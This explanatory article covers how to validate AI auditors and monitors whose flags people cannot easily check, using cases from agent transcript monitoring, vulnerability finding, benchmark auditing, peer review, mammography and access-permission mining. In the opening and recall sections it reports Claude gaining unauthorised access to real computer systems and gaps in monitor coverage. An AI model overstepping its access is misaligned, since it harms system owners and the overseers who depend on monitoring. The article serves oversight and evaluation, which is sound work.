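# Validating AI oversight tools that flag problems humans cannot independently confirm

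## What an AI auditor's flags mean and why some cannot be checked

An AI auditor is an AI system that examines records or other systems and reports suspected violations of a rule. The records may be code, lists of file permissions, transcripts of other AI systems at work, or scientific papers. A flag is a report that a particular record contains a violation. Organisations use AI auditors when they have more records than their staff can read, which also makes the auditors hard to validate, because nobody can recheck every record and count the mistakes. A validator mainly wants to know what share of the flags are right and what share of the real violations the auditor finds. Both shares are harder to estimate when nobody available can confirm or refute some of the flags.

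AI auditors often review transcripts of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them triggered by the company's own tests. Designers of AI benchmarks use similar tools to catch cheating. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an AI judge that raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents.

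In code, the suspected violation is usually a security vulnerability. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate findings by 2 November 2026 on a public dashboard of its search through open-source software. A third field is access permissions, for which Microsoft described an Access Review Agent in Entra, its identity-management service. The agent recommended whether a user should keep a given permission, using signals such as whether the user had signed in recently, and a human reviewer made the decision. The change log *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records that Microsoft removed references to the agent from its governance documentation on 1 April 2026.

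### The basic measures

A hypothetical organisation has 100,000 records, 500 of which contain a violation. Its AI auditor flags 1,200 records, and 400 of those flags are correct. These figures are enough to fill in a two-by-two table of flagged and unflagged records, with and without violations.

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,700 | 98,800 |
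| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right (400 of 1,200, or 33%). Recall, which medical statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of violations that the auditor flags (400 of 500, or 80%). Specificity is the share of harmless records that the auditor does not flag (98,700 of 99,500, or 99.2%). Prevalence is the share of all records that contain a violation (0.5%).

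Accuracy, the share of all records that the auditor classifies correctly, is of little use here. The auditor in the example scores 99.1%, which is lower than the 99.5% that a program would score if it never flagged anything.

*PROBE* (2026), a study of how to audit AI agents' compliance with policies, provides a real table of this kind. Human annotators agreed on labels for 207 instances and found violations in 42. An AI judge flagged 159 of the same instances, 38 of them correctly, and missed 4 violations. Its recall was therefore 90%, but high recall is easy to achieve by flagging most instances. Its precision was 24%, and it left only 44 of the 165 harmless instances unflagged, a specificity of 27%.

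### Why a specific auditor can still be wrong most of the time

In the invented example, the auditor wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred harmless records, yet two-thirds of its flags are wrong. This follows from Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a violation into the probability of a violation given a flag.

Draw one record at random. It contains a violation and carries a flag with probability recall × prevalence, which is 0.80 × 0.005 = 0.004. It is harmless and carries a flag with probability (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence), which is about 0.00804 × 0.995 = 0.008. Every flag arises in one of these two ways, so

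precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

and the result is 0.004 ÷ 0.012, or one third. Put another way, the auditor flags a violation about 100 times as readily as it flags a harmless record, but there are 199 harmless records for every violation.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000; earlier version presented in 1999) applied this argument to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log entries a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten entries, so prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to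 be true. At the same false-alarm rate but a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% of alarms would be true. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect recall. Axelsson acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. When violations are rare, precision depends mainly on how often the detector flags harmless records.

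The same is true of the invented auditor. If it found all 500 violations instead of 400, precision would rise only from 33% to 38%. Halving the false flags instead would raise it to 50%. To reach 90% with recall unchanged, the auditor could raise at most about 44 false flags among 99,500 harmless records, a specificity of 99.96%.

Precision also depends on how common violations are, even if the auditor itself doesn't change. With the same recall and specificity, about 84% of flags would be right at a prevalence of 5%, but fewer than 5% would be right at a prevalence of 0.05%. A validator can therefore learn little about how the tool performs on ordinary records from its precision on a test set with a high share of violations.

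An auditor that looks for rare violations can still have high precision. By November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate vulnerabilities for Anthropic and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the candidates that no firm had reviewed.

### Why a person may be unable to confirm a flag

A flag is uncheckable if no procedure available to the validator at the time can confirm or refute it. Another validator, or the same one later, may be able to check it, because some but not all of the obstacles can be overcome with more money or time.

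The plainest obstacle is the human labor that checking requires. Firms working for Anthropic check candidate vulnerabilities by reproducing them, judging whether they are real and rating their severity. By November 2026 they had done this for about one candidate in six, and Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step". In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported that 1,752 of the 6,202 findings the model had rated high or critical had been assessed. This obstacle is temporary, and it is mild for the validator, who cannot check every flag but can choose which ones to check.

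Money helps less when a check needs rare expertise. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature*, describe a system in which a language model reads papers' titles and abstracts and reports whether a paper solves or refutes an open problem in database or AI research. One author, assisted by a model, checked all 41 such verdicts and judged 9 correct, 30 partly correct and 2 wrong. The authors acknowledge that this falls short of judgement by specialists in each problem, and that they themselves decided where to draw the line between "correct" and "partly". Specialists could presumably settle many of the 30. The obstacle is temporary if someone has the knowledge and time to check a flag, but it lasts if the flag rests on reasoning that no living specialist can follow.

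Flags on access permissions are more often hard to check because the relevant knowledge is split among several people. Suppose an auditor flags an engineer's access to the payroll database. Her manager knows what her job requires, the database's owner knows what the permission allows, and a third person may have approved the access for a migration project last spring. If so, the access is an intended exception, an authorised departure from the usual pattern that looks like a violation. The reviewer often knows none of this. Microsoft concedes that access reviewers face long lists with little context and end up rubber-stamping them.

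Microsoft's review form also lets reviewers answer "Don't know". According to Microsoft, the user then keeps the access, and the audit log records the choice. Counting every retained permission as a wrong flag would therefore treat "Don't know" answers as evidence against the auditor.

Missing context can also prevent someone reading a transcript from checking a flag. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human annotator checked AI judges' verdicts on 30 audits and could answer "can't tell". The annotator gave that answer twice, both times for a judge called "locked source", the only one for which the study also withheld whether an explicit policy had been in force. Scattered knowledge is a temporary obstacle while the people who hold it are still around and remember it, but the obstacle becomes permanent once they have left and no written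 record survives.

Other flags concern something that has not happened yet. An auditor may report that an account is likely to leak data, which nobody can confirm or rule out from today's records. Even after a security firm has reproduced a vulnerability, the software's maintainers still have to decide whether it needs fixing. Of 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 629 had a patch by early November 2026, and Anthropic describes patches as a lagging indicator. People can normally check such flags by waiting, unless somebody acts on them first. An organisation that revokes a suspicious permission will never learn whether its holder would have misused it.

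Spending more money or waiting longer does not help confirm a flag when the rule itself is unclear. *Offscript* (2025) tested whether chatbots obey their users' standing instructions. An AI auditor flagged violations for 84.6% of the 65 instructions in the study, and two experts then judged independently whether the flags were right. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.38, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, the auditor had explicitly asked the chatbot to reproduce American spellings word for word, and the chatbot complied, against its user's standing instruction. The study calls this technically a violation but of no real concern to a user, and the experts could not have decided between those descriptions by reading more.

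Experts do not always disagree in such work. The annotators in *PROBE* disagreed on only one instance, so some policies clearly have a definite answer. But an unclear rule can change precision substantially even when no one disputes the facts. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's study, the model reported 32 times that a paper "refutes" an AI problem. Eight of those reports were correct if the word meant contradicting some claim in the problem's description, but none were correct if it meant showing that the problem has a negative answer. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute much of this to the catalogue, where most entries pose a question rather than make a claim that a paper could refute.

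Security flags can be ambiguous in a similar way. According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the true-positive rate includes "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address, for instance because they fall outside what the project tries to defend against. A maintainer may apply a narrower test. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recalls that of five findings reported to the curl project, which makes a data-transfer tool, three were false, one was a bug but not a vulnerability, and one was a confirmed vulnerability. Garrity writes for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability intelligence, and five findings are too few to overturn a rate drawn from thousands, but they illustrate that a flag can identify a real bug that is not a vulnerability. Such flags can be checked only after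 whoever is responsible for the rule decides what it means.

### Why recall is a separate problem

To measure precision, a validator needs to know which flagged records are actual violations. In the invented example, the auditor flags 1,200 records and gives a location and usually a reason for each. Recall also depends on how many violations are among the other 98,800 records, which the auditor did not flag.

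Suppose instead that the organisation has 2,000 violations and the auditor has missed 1,600 of them. It could still raise the same 1,200 flags, with the same 400 correct. Precision would still be 33% and specificity about 99.2%, but recall would be 20% instead of 80%. Even a validator who checked every flag without error could not tell the two situations apart, because the checked flags determine only the product of recall and prevalence. Finding 400 correct flags in 100,000 records is consistent with 80% recall and 0.5% prevalence, or with 20% recall and 2% prevalence. A validator therefore cannot use Bayes' rule to calculate recall from precision without knowing prevalence from another source. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru faced the same limit. No one has a list of the open problems that researchers have solved since 2015, so an audit of the system's outputs "can measure precision and cannot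 measure recall".

Reading unflagged records at random is a slow way to find missed violations. With 100 missed violations among 98,800 records, a reader would go through nearly a thousand records for each one found, and would have to recognise it without a flag to point it out.

Anthropic found a gap of this sort in its own transcript search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and in July 2026 it disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, staff noticed that the scan had left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. They found a fourth incident in that set, which could not have been inferred from the three correct flags. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which is some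 reassurance. However, Claude read only the roughly 2% of transcripts that the first stage passed on, so an incident that the first stage missed would not have been flagged.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. A similar caution applies here, because employees report only what they notice, so the comparison cannot reveal violations that both they and the monitor missed.

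## Deciding what counts as a correct flag and how to confirm one

### The definition, the unit and the verdicts

Before scoring any flag, a validator has to write down what counts as a violation. "Excessive access" is too vague. "A permission that the holder's current job does not require and that nobody with authority has approved" is better, because the person checking a flag then knows which facts to look up. The definition is best written before anyone sees the flags, since someone writing it afterwards can drift towards whichever reading suits the auditor's output.

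The definition also has to say what counts as one violation. Suppose the 400 correct flags in the invented example all trace back to 50 badly designed roles, each of which gives eight people access they should not have, while each of the 800 wrong flags has a separate cause. Precision is 33% by record but only 6% by cause (50 of 850). An organisation needs the figure by record if it must open every flagged record, and the figure by cause if it wants to know how many separate faults it will find.

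*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces BenchGuard, an AI auditor that looks for faults in benchmarks for AI agents, gives two practical rules for counting faults by cause. Two findings count as one fault if a single repair would remove both, and one finding counts as two faults if part of it could be repaired while the rest remained.

Each flag then needs a verdict, and "right" and "wrong" are not enough.

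| Verdict | When it applies | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The record breaks the written rule | Counts as right |
| Intended exception | The record looks like a violation, but somebody with authority allowed it | Counts as wrong, with its own tally |
| Invalid | The auditor misread the record, invented a fact or applied a rule that does not exist | Counts as wrong |
| Unresolved | Nobody available could settle the matter | Stays out of both counts, and the validator reports the number |

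Intended exceptions are worth counting separately from misreadings because they have a different remedy. Giving the auditor access to approval records may stop it from flagging most intended exceptions, whereas reducing misreadings requires a better auditor. A system's owners can often recognise an exception when outsiders cannot, although owners make mistakes too.

Unresolved flags can greatly affect a tool's measured precision. For example, reviewers of 1,200 flags might find 340 correct and 700 wrong, and be unable to settle 160. Precision is 28% if all the unresolved flags are wrong and 42% if all are correct. Leaving them out gives 33%, but that is a fair estimate only if unresolved flags are correct about as often as the others. There is seldom a reason to assume this, because whatever made a flag hard to settle may also make it more or less likely to be correct.

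### Why a problem that experts did not report may still be real

The easiest way to score an auditor is to compare its flags with a list of problems that experts have already found. This measures how many of the listed problems the auditor finds, but not its precision, because a flag that isn't on the list may be wrong or may point to a problem the experts missed.

Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Each task has an instruction, a reference solution and a method of scoring answers, and BenchGuard looks for contradictions between them. Experts had independently reviewed the same 50 tasks and revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 separate issues. Five AI models, each running BenchGuard on its own, together identified 20 of the 24 exactly, or 23 if partial matches count. The best single model identified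 13 exactly. But of the models' 383 findings, 272 did not even partly match anything on the experts' list.

The instruction for one task is to find all genes whose activity differs significantly between groups, but the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this discrepancy, which the experts had not flagged. A score based on the experts' list would count all five flags as wrong, which is why Tu and colleagues call their figure a "human alignment rate, not true precision".

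Tu and colleagues suspect that the experts passed over the dropped samples because the solution's writer had a sound methodological reason for dropping them. If so, the flag is valid under a rule that instructions must mention every step that changes the answer, but the case is an intended exception under a rule against unsound analysis. They list it as a strong possible inconsistency, not a confirmed defect.

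Crediting all 272 unmatched findings would be just as mistaken. Tu and colleagues sorted them in under an hour:

- 112 were complaints about scoring that did not demonstrate any harm.
- 48 disputed defensible scientific choices.
- 44 asked for information that the test environment already supplied.
- 44 asked for clarifications that would not affect the score.
- 24 pointed to contradictions that could change an answer, though these came down to five distinct problems.

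On these counts, 29% of all findings were right if only full or partial matches with the experts' list qualify. Adding the 24 contradictions that the experts missed raises the share to 35%, and adding the harmless clarifications raises it to 47%. Deciding whether a harmless omission is a violation therefore affects the share more than including the problems the experts missed. The tool's builders sorted the findings themselves, so the split is not independent evidence.

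A more labor-intensive method is to have experts judge every flag directly. Kim, Yoon and colleagues did this for scientific peer review in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). They collected human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, had three AI models review the same manuscripts, and split all the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating them. A criticism counted as correct if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly.

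By this measure, 82% to 86% of the AI models' criticisms were correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer and 79% for its lowest-rated one. About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review. The scientists judged 82% of those correct, against 84% of the criticisms that a human had also raised, a difference that was not statistically significant. Knowing whether a human had raised the same criticism was therefore almost no help in judging whether it was correct, and about one in six of the shared criticisms was incorrect.

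In *PRISM*, Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this expert labour with an AI judge. They collected every flaw that human reviewers or five automated reviewing systems alleged in 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. The judge read each manuscript and labelled each alleged flaw as valid or hallucinated, a category that also covered misreadings and unreasonable requests. It was not given the number of reviewers who had raised each flaw. Of the valid flaws that humans raised, 84% were each raised by only one reviewer, so requiring two reviewers to agree would have discarded most of them.

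The share of hallucinated flaws ranged from about 3.6% for the system Reviewer2 to about 16.2% for CycleReviewer. Loc and colleagues describe both figures as lower bounds because the judge tended not to reject flaws, especially generic ones. When experienced researchers rechecked the flaws in 30 papers, they agreed with the judge about validity 77% of the time. The 23% disagreement rate is larger than either hallucination rate, so the hallucination rates are rough estimates at best.

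### How reviewers' errors change measured precision

The reference standard is the procedure whose verdict the validator treats as the truth. If it consists of people reading flags, their mistakes go straight into the result:

measured precision = (true precision × share of right flags accepted) + ((1 − true precision) × share of wrong flags accepted)

In the invented example, 400 of the 1,200 flags are right, so true precision is 33%. Suppose the reviewers accept 70% of the right flags, because some violations are too subtle for them, and 5% of the wrong ones. They accept 280 right flags and 40 wrong ones, so measured precision is 320 of 1,200, or 27%. If more trusting reviewers accept 95% of the right flags and 20% of the wrong ones, measured precision is 45%. The errors cancel out if reviewers accept 70% of the right flags and 15% of the wrong ones. Measured precision is then 33%, the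 same as true precision, although 240 of the 1,200 verdicts are mistaken.

The distortion grows as the auditor improves. If reviewers accept 70% of correct flags and 5% of incorrect ones, an auditor whose flags are right 90% of the time would score 63.5%, and a perfect one would score 70%. Past a certain point, the score mostly reflects the reviewers' limits. An auditor that finds problems people cannot see is therefore likely to be underrated when human judgment is the reference.

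Even well-matched experts disagree about correctness often enough to matter. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct 86% of the time. Because both called most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided ratings and was 0.82. The raters still disagreed on about 14% of the criticisms, while the gap between the AI models and the best human reviewers was only 6 to 10 percentage points.

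An existing answer key can be less accurate than newly calculated answers. MedCalc-Bench tests whether AI models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes, and earlier AI models helped produce its answer key. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) ran an AI auditor five times on each of 1,047 answers. They flagged the 279 answers in which at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. Separately, AI agents recalculated the scores without seeing the original answers. Physicians then worked through 50 of the cases where the original and new answers differed most, usually without seeing either answer. The physicians' answers matched the new answer in 37 cases and the original in 10.

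If the physicians were right, the original answer was therefore wrong in about four out of five of these cases. This error rate does not apply to the rest of the benchmark, because Ye and colleagues chose the 50 cases for their disagreement. Each case also had only one physician, so any mistake that physician made would be treated as correct. Leading AI models appeared 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate when Ye and colleagues graded them with the original answers instead of the corrected ones.

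### Reproducing the effect

Some flags cannot be confirmed by reading alone. If a flag concerns what a system will do, the validator can try to trigger that behavior. This works for software vulnerabilities, faulty calculations and tests that reject correct answers.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a case where checking a flag by reading would have been slow and unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a non-specialist researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it. The attack that exploits this weakness runs from start to finish on a computer, so a checker can run it and see whether it works. For a similar attack on a cipher, Anthropic describes a test in which the checker picks a random key, runs the attack and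 sees whether it recovers that key.

The same model also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The attack requires an adversary to get 2<sup>105</sup> messages of their choice encrypted, so nobody can run it. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

Outside confirmation of the HAWK result came from the scheme's designers, who had the most reason to dispute it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic thanked them for helping to verify the attack. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that they withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published. The Hacker News found it still on the US standards agency's list of candidates that day.

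A successful run proves only that the attack worked in that run. For HAWK's smallest key size, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, so only mathematical analysis supports the conclusion that they are also weaker than HAWK's designers thought. The model also wrote its own verification program, and a careful validator would want someone else to choose the keys and run the test. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that a flag is wrong, because the person trying may have used the wrong software version or settings.

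Reproducing a flagged problem does not help confirm flags about what people are entitled to do. For example, logging in to the payroll database with an engineer's account shows that the permission works, but not whether the engineer should have it.

### Checking a proof by machine

A validator can sometimes restate a flag as a mathematical claim and have a computer check a proof of it. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from stated assumptions, so nobody has to understand the argument to know that it holds.

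Computer checks can confirm a proof that is too long for anyone to confirm by reading, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines with his own computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

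People still have to check the statement. A proof settles only the formalised claim, and a subtle mistake in a definition can turn a famous conjecture into something trivial. It helps if the statement predates the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which gave later checkers something to compare with.

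They also have to look for hidden assumptions and for placeholders that stand in for missing steps. In a chat archive of the Lean community, the creator of an earlier project on the Riemann hypothesis conceded having treated its first version "more like a sketch than a finished formalization", and said that a rebuilt version had removed all axioms and placeholders. These repairs show why it isn't enough for a file to look like a formal proof.

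The right verdict is "unresolved" until the checker finishes. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, describes how the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster followed this rule with a set of results on the equations of fluid flow. He released three with Lean-verified proofs and held back another because its verification was still running.

Proof is a good way to confirm an AI auditor's flags about code and formal policies. A validator could prove that a program can read past the end of its memory, or that a set of access rules lets a contractor open the payroll files. The result depends on how accurately the formal model describes the real system. If the model leaves out a firewall that blocks the contractor, the flag is wrong even though the proof is sound. The proof also does not show whether the contractor should have access, unless someone has written down who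 is entitled to it as a rule.

### Applying a stronger test

A record may not contain the information needed to tell whether a flag is correct. The validator then needs a different source, such as server logs to check an AI agent's account of what it did. Medicine has the best-studied examples, because doctors often give every patient a cheap test and only a few a better one.

ScreenTrustMRI is a Swedish trial of an AI tool that scores mammograms. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, applied the tool to mammograms from 59,354 women and selected the women whose images radiologists had read as negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. Of the 3,821 women they invited, 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to an MRI scan, which detects breast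 cancer more reliably than a mammogram, and 559 had one.

The scans and follow-up biopsies found 36 cancers, or 64 per 1,000 women scanned. If each high score counts as a flag for cancer, 6.4% of the flags were right. That precision is low by most standards, but the yield was higher than in the Dutch DENSE trial, which chose women for MRI by breast density and found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. The comparison is approximate because the two trials studied different populations.

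The stronger test left cases unresolved too. Radiologists saw something suspicious on 95 women's scans, but 24 of the women had no biopsy, mostly because doctors could not find the spot again with ultrasound. Salim and colleagues classed these cases as incomplete instead of benign. Cancer was confirmed in 38% of the 95 women, or 51% of the 71 who had a biopsy. If all 24 incomplete cases had turned out to be cancer, the share among the 95 would have been 63%.

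These results may not apply to all the invited women, because only 34% took part and they may differ from those who declined. The AI score combined visible signs of cancer with each woman's underlying risk and the chance that her tissue would hide a tumour. Finding a cancer therefore confirms that the woman was a good candidate for a scan, but not that the tool had detected that tumour. The same problem arises when an AI auditor flags a transcript for one reason and an investigator finds a different violation in it.

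The trial's main question is whether the extra scans reduce advanced cancer over 27 months. The trial's leader, Strand (2026), wrote in *Forskningsrapport*, an April 2026 report to a Swedish breast cancer charity, that the group had just submitted those results for publication. The results are about whether acting on the flags helps patients, but a flag can be correct even if acting on it doesn't help.

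### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can confirm a flag that no current test can. Breast screening researchers, for example, use interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) uses them to compare AI-supported screening with standard reading by two radiologists in the randomised MASAI trial. According to ReachMD, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

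Later outcomes can confirm flags that experts would reject even in hindsight. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images for 46 interval cancers, knowing that cancer had followed, and still judged the images truly negative in 19 cases. The AI model had given seven of those 19 an intermediate or high risk score. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a larger Swiss sample, radiologists found no abnormality in 82 of 119 interval cancer cases.

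The AI model may not have detected those seven cancers. A tumour may have started growing after the screening, in which case the high score was correct by chance or reflected general risk. An outcome confirms a flag only if the violation existed when the auditor raised the flag, or if the flag was explicitly a forecast. A longer wait makes it harder to tell violations that already existed from those that arose later, so the validator should set the waiting period in advance.

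If someone follows a flagged case and no problem appears, that can count as evidence against the flag. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined 120 mammograms that two AI models had both ranked in their top 5%. The women had no cancer diagnosis in up to six years of follow-up. In about 70% of the mammograms, the models had marked only calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are often harmless. The two models had made the same kind of mistake, so agreement between auditors is not enough to confirm a flag.

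Some studies don't wait for follow-up to confirm every negative case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* counted a case as negative if follow-up found no cancer or if the radiologists recommended no further examination. Under that rule, the radiologists' decision to dismiss an AI flag is also used as evidence that the flag was wrong.

### Showing experts the auditor's evidence

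An expert who could not have found a problem alone may recognise it once the auditor shows where to look. Experts can confirm flags this way when the evidence is short enough to check, such as two contradictory lines in a long file. Tu and colleagues could sort 272 findings in under an hour largely because each one cited the relevant part of the benchmark.

A persuasive explanation can win over an expert whether or not it is right. In the MedCalc audit, a physician read the AI auditor's critiques of seven flagged answers and agreed with all seven. He had chosen the cases from his own specialty, and he saw each critique before giving a verdict. Seven cases is also a very small sample, since an auditor whose flags were right only 65% of the time would still be right on all seven about once in twenty tries. The 50 cases that physicians recalculated, mostly without seeing either answer, are much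 better evidence.

Context can affect an expert's verdict on a flag as much as argument can. The two radiologists who reviewed the 120 mammograms for Martiniussen and colleagues knew that no cancer had followed. They rated 56 of 60 as clearly negative when they had earlier images of the same woman for comparison, but only 35 of 60 when they did not. An expert who sees the auditor's evidence but not the history of the case may therefore fail to rule out a wrong flag.

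A validator can keep some of the benefit of showing experts the AI's evidence, and limit its persuasive effect, by recording their opinions before and after they see that evidence. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software shows a warning and marks the location if a radiologist judges a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI score is high enough. It then records whether the radiologist changes the assessment. A change shows that the evidence was convincing, and a biopsy can then establish whether the change was correct. Where no such test exists, the validator can mix in flags known to be wrong, with equally polished explanations, and count how many the experts accept.

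## How tools that find wrong access permissions were evaluated

Researchers built tools to find wrong access permissions long before AI auditors existed. They seldom had a complete list of the mistakes to score the tools against, so they invented data with known answers, predicted held-back data, or asked the people who controlled the permissions.

### How role mining produces suspects

An organisation can give each employee permissions one at a time, or it can define roles such as "accountant" that bundle permissions together. Role mining is the attempt to infer suitable roles from the permissions people already hold. Its input is a table with a row for each user and a column for each permission, where a 1 means the user has that permission.

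| | Ledger | Payroll | Source code | Build server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two roles account for 12 of the 13 permissions in this table. The accounts role covers the ledger and payroll, and the engineering role covers the source code and build server. The remaining permission, Dev's access to payroll, fits neither role, so it may be a mistake. A tool can flag missing permissions in the same way. For example, if Chloe had no access to payroll, she would probably need it.

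Whether a tool flags Dev depends on how closely its roles must fit the table. A third role containing only payroll would reproduce the table exactly, so the tool would flag nothing. *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (Frank, Buhmann and Basin, 2018) criticises tools that fix the number of roles or the closeness of fit in advance, because these can turn exceptional and possibly unwarranted permissions into roles.

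They also point out that the table alone cannot show whether an exception is a mistake. Dev's row would look the same whether his payroll access was intended or left over from an earlier job. Without further information, a role miner can at most give an expert a list of exceptions, ideally with the least likely permissions first. Checking that list is still much less work than checking every pair of user and permission.

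Molloy (2010) is more hopeful. His doctoral thesis, *Automatic Migration to Role-Based Access Control*, proposes that the strength of a pattern can help to separate role permissions, legitimate exceptions and errors: role permissions recur across many users, legitimate exceptions recur a little, and errors hardly recur at all. That would work if approved exceptions usually came in groups, but a single approved exception is as rare as a single mistake. Permissions with few holders are also common in practice. In one large organisation's data, with over 3,000 users and over 3,000 permissions, more than 1,200 permissions had fewer than five holders and 409 had only one. Molloy distinguishes an exception from an error by what the administrator intended, which the permissions table does not record.

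A role miner can also miss a mistake that is widespread. If someone had accidentally given payroll access to all three engineers, the miner would treat it as access that engineers need, and might flag the next engineer who lacked it. Molloy accepts that permissions alone cannot reveal such errors.

### Recovering invented roles

Researchers who invent an organisation know its true roles because they created them. Molloy, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating Role Mining Algorithms*, used invented organisations to compare nine role miners. They generated roles and assigned them to users, gave each tool only the resulting permissions, and compared the roles it returned with the originals.

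They measured the likeness of two roles with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of permissions in both roles divided by the number in either. If the original role contains the ledger and payroll, and the tool returns the ledger, payroll and source code, the coefficient is 2/3. To score a whole set of roles, they took each mined role, found the original role most like it, and averaged these best matches:

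similarity = average, over all mined roles, of the highest Jaccard coefficient with any original role

Molloy's thesis later described a flaw in this score. Several mined roles can match the same original role, so a tool could return fifty near-copies of the accounts role, miss the engineering role and still score well. The score behaves more like precision than recall. The thesis replaces it with one that matches each role at most once and penalizes unmatched roles.

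Molloy and colleagues generated their organisations in three ways, each with 500 users and 1,000 permissions:

- The random generator gives each role a random set of permissions and each user a random set of roles.
- The tree-based generator divides a company into departments and offices. Some permissions belong to the whole company, some to one department and some to one office, and nobody holds a permission that belongs to another department or office.
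- The two-layer generator puts permissions into functional roles and bundles those into business roles. Users receive only business roles.

Two tools, HierarchicalMiner and Graph Optimization, did well on the random and two-layer data. On the two-layer data, the first 40 or so roles that HierarchicalMiner returned were almost identical to the originals. HPr, which is designed to use as few roles as possible, was among the weakest. On the tree-based data, however, HierarchicalMiner and Graph Optimization were among the worst. The best were HPr and HPe, a related tool that minimises the number of links between users, roles and permissions. No tool recovered the roles in the tree-based data as closely as the best tools had recovered those in the other datasets.

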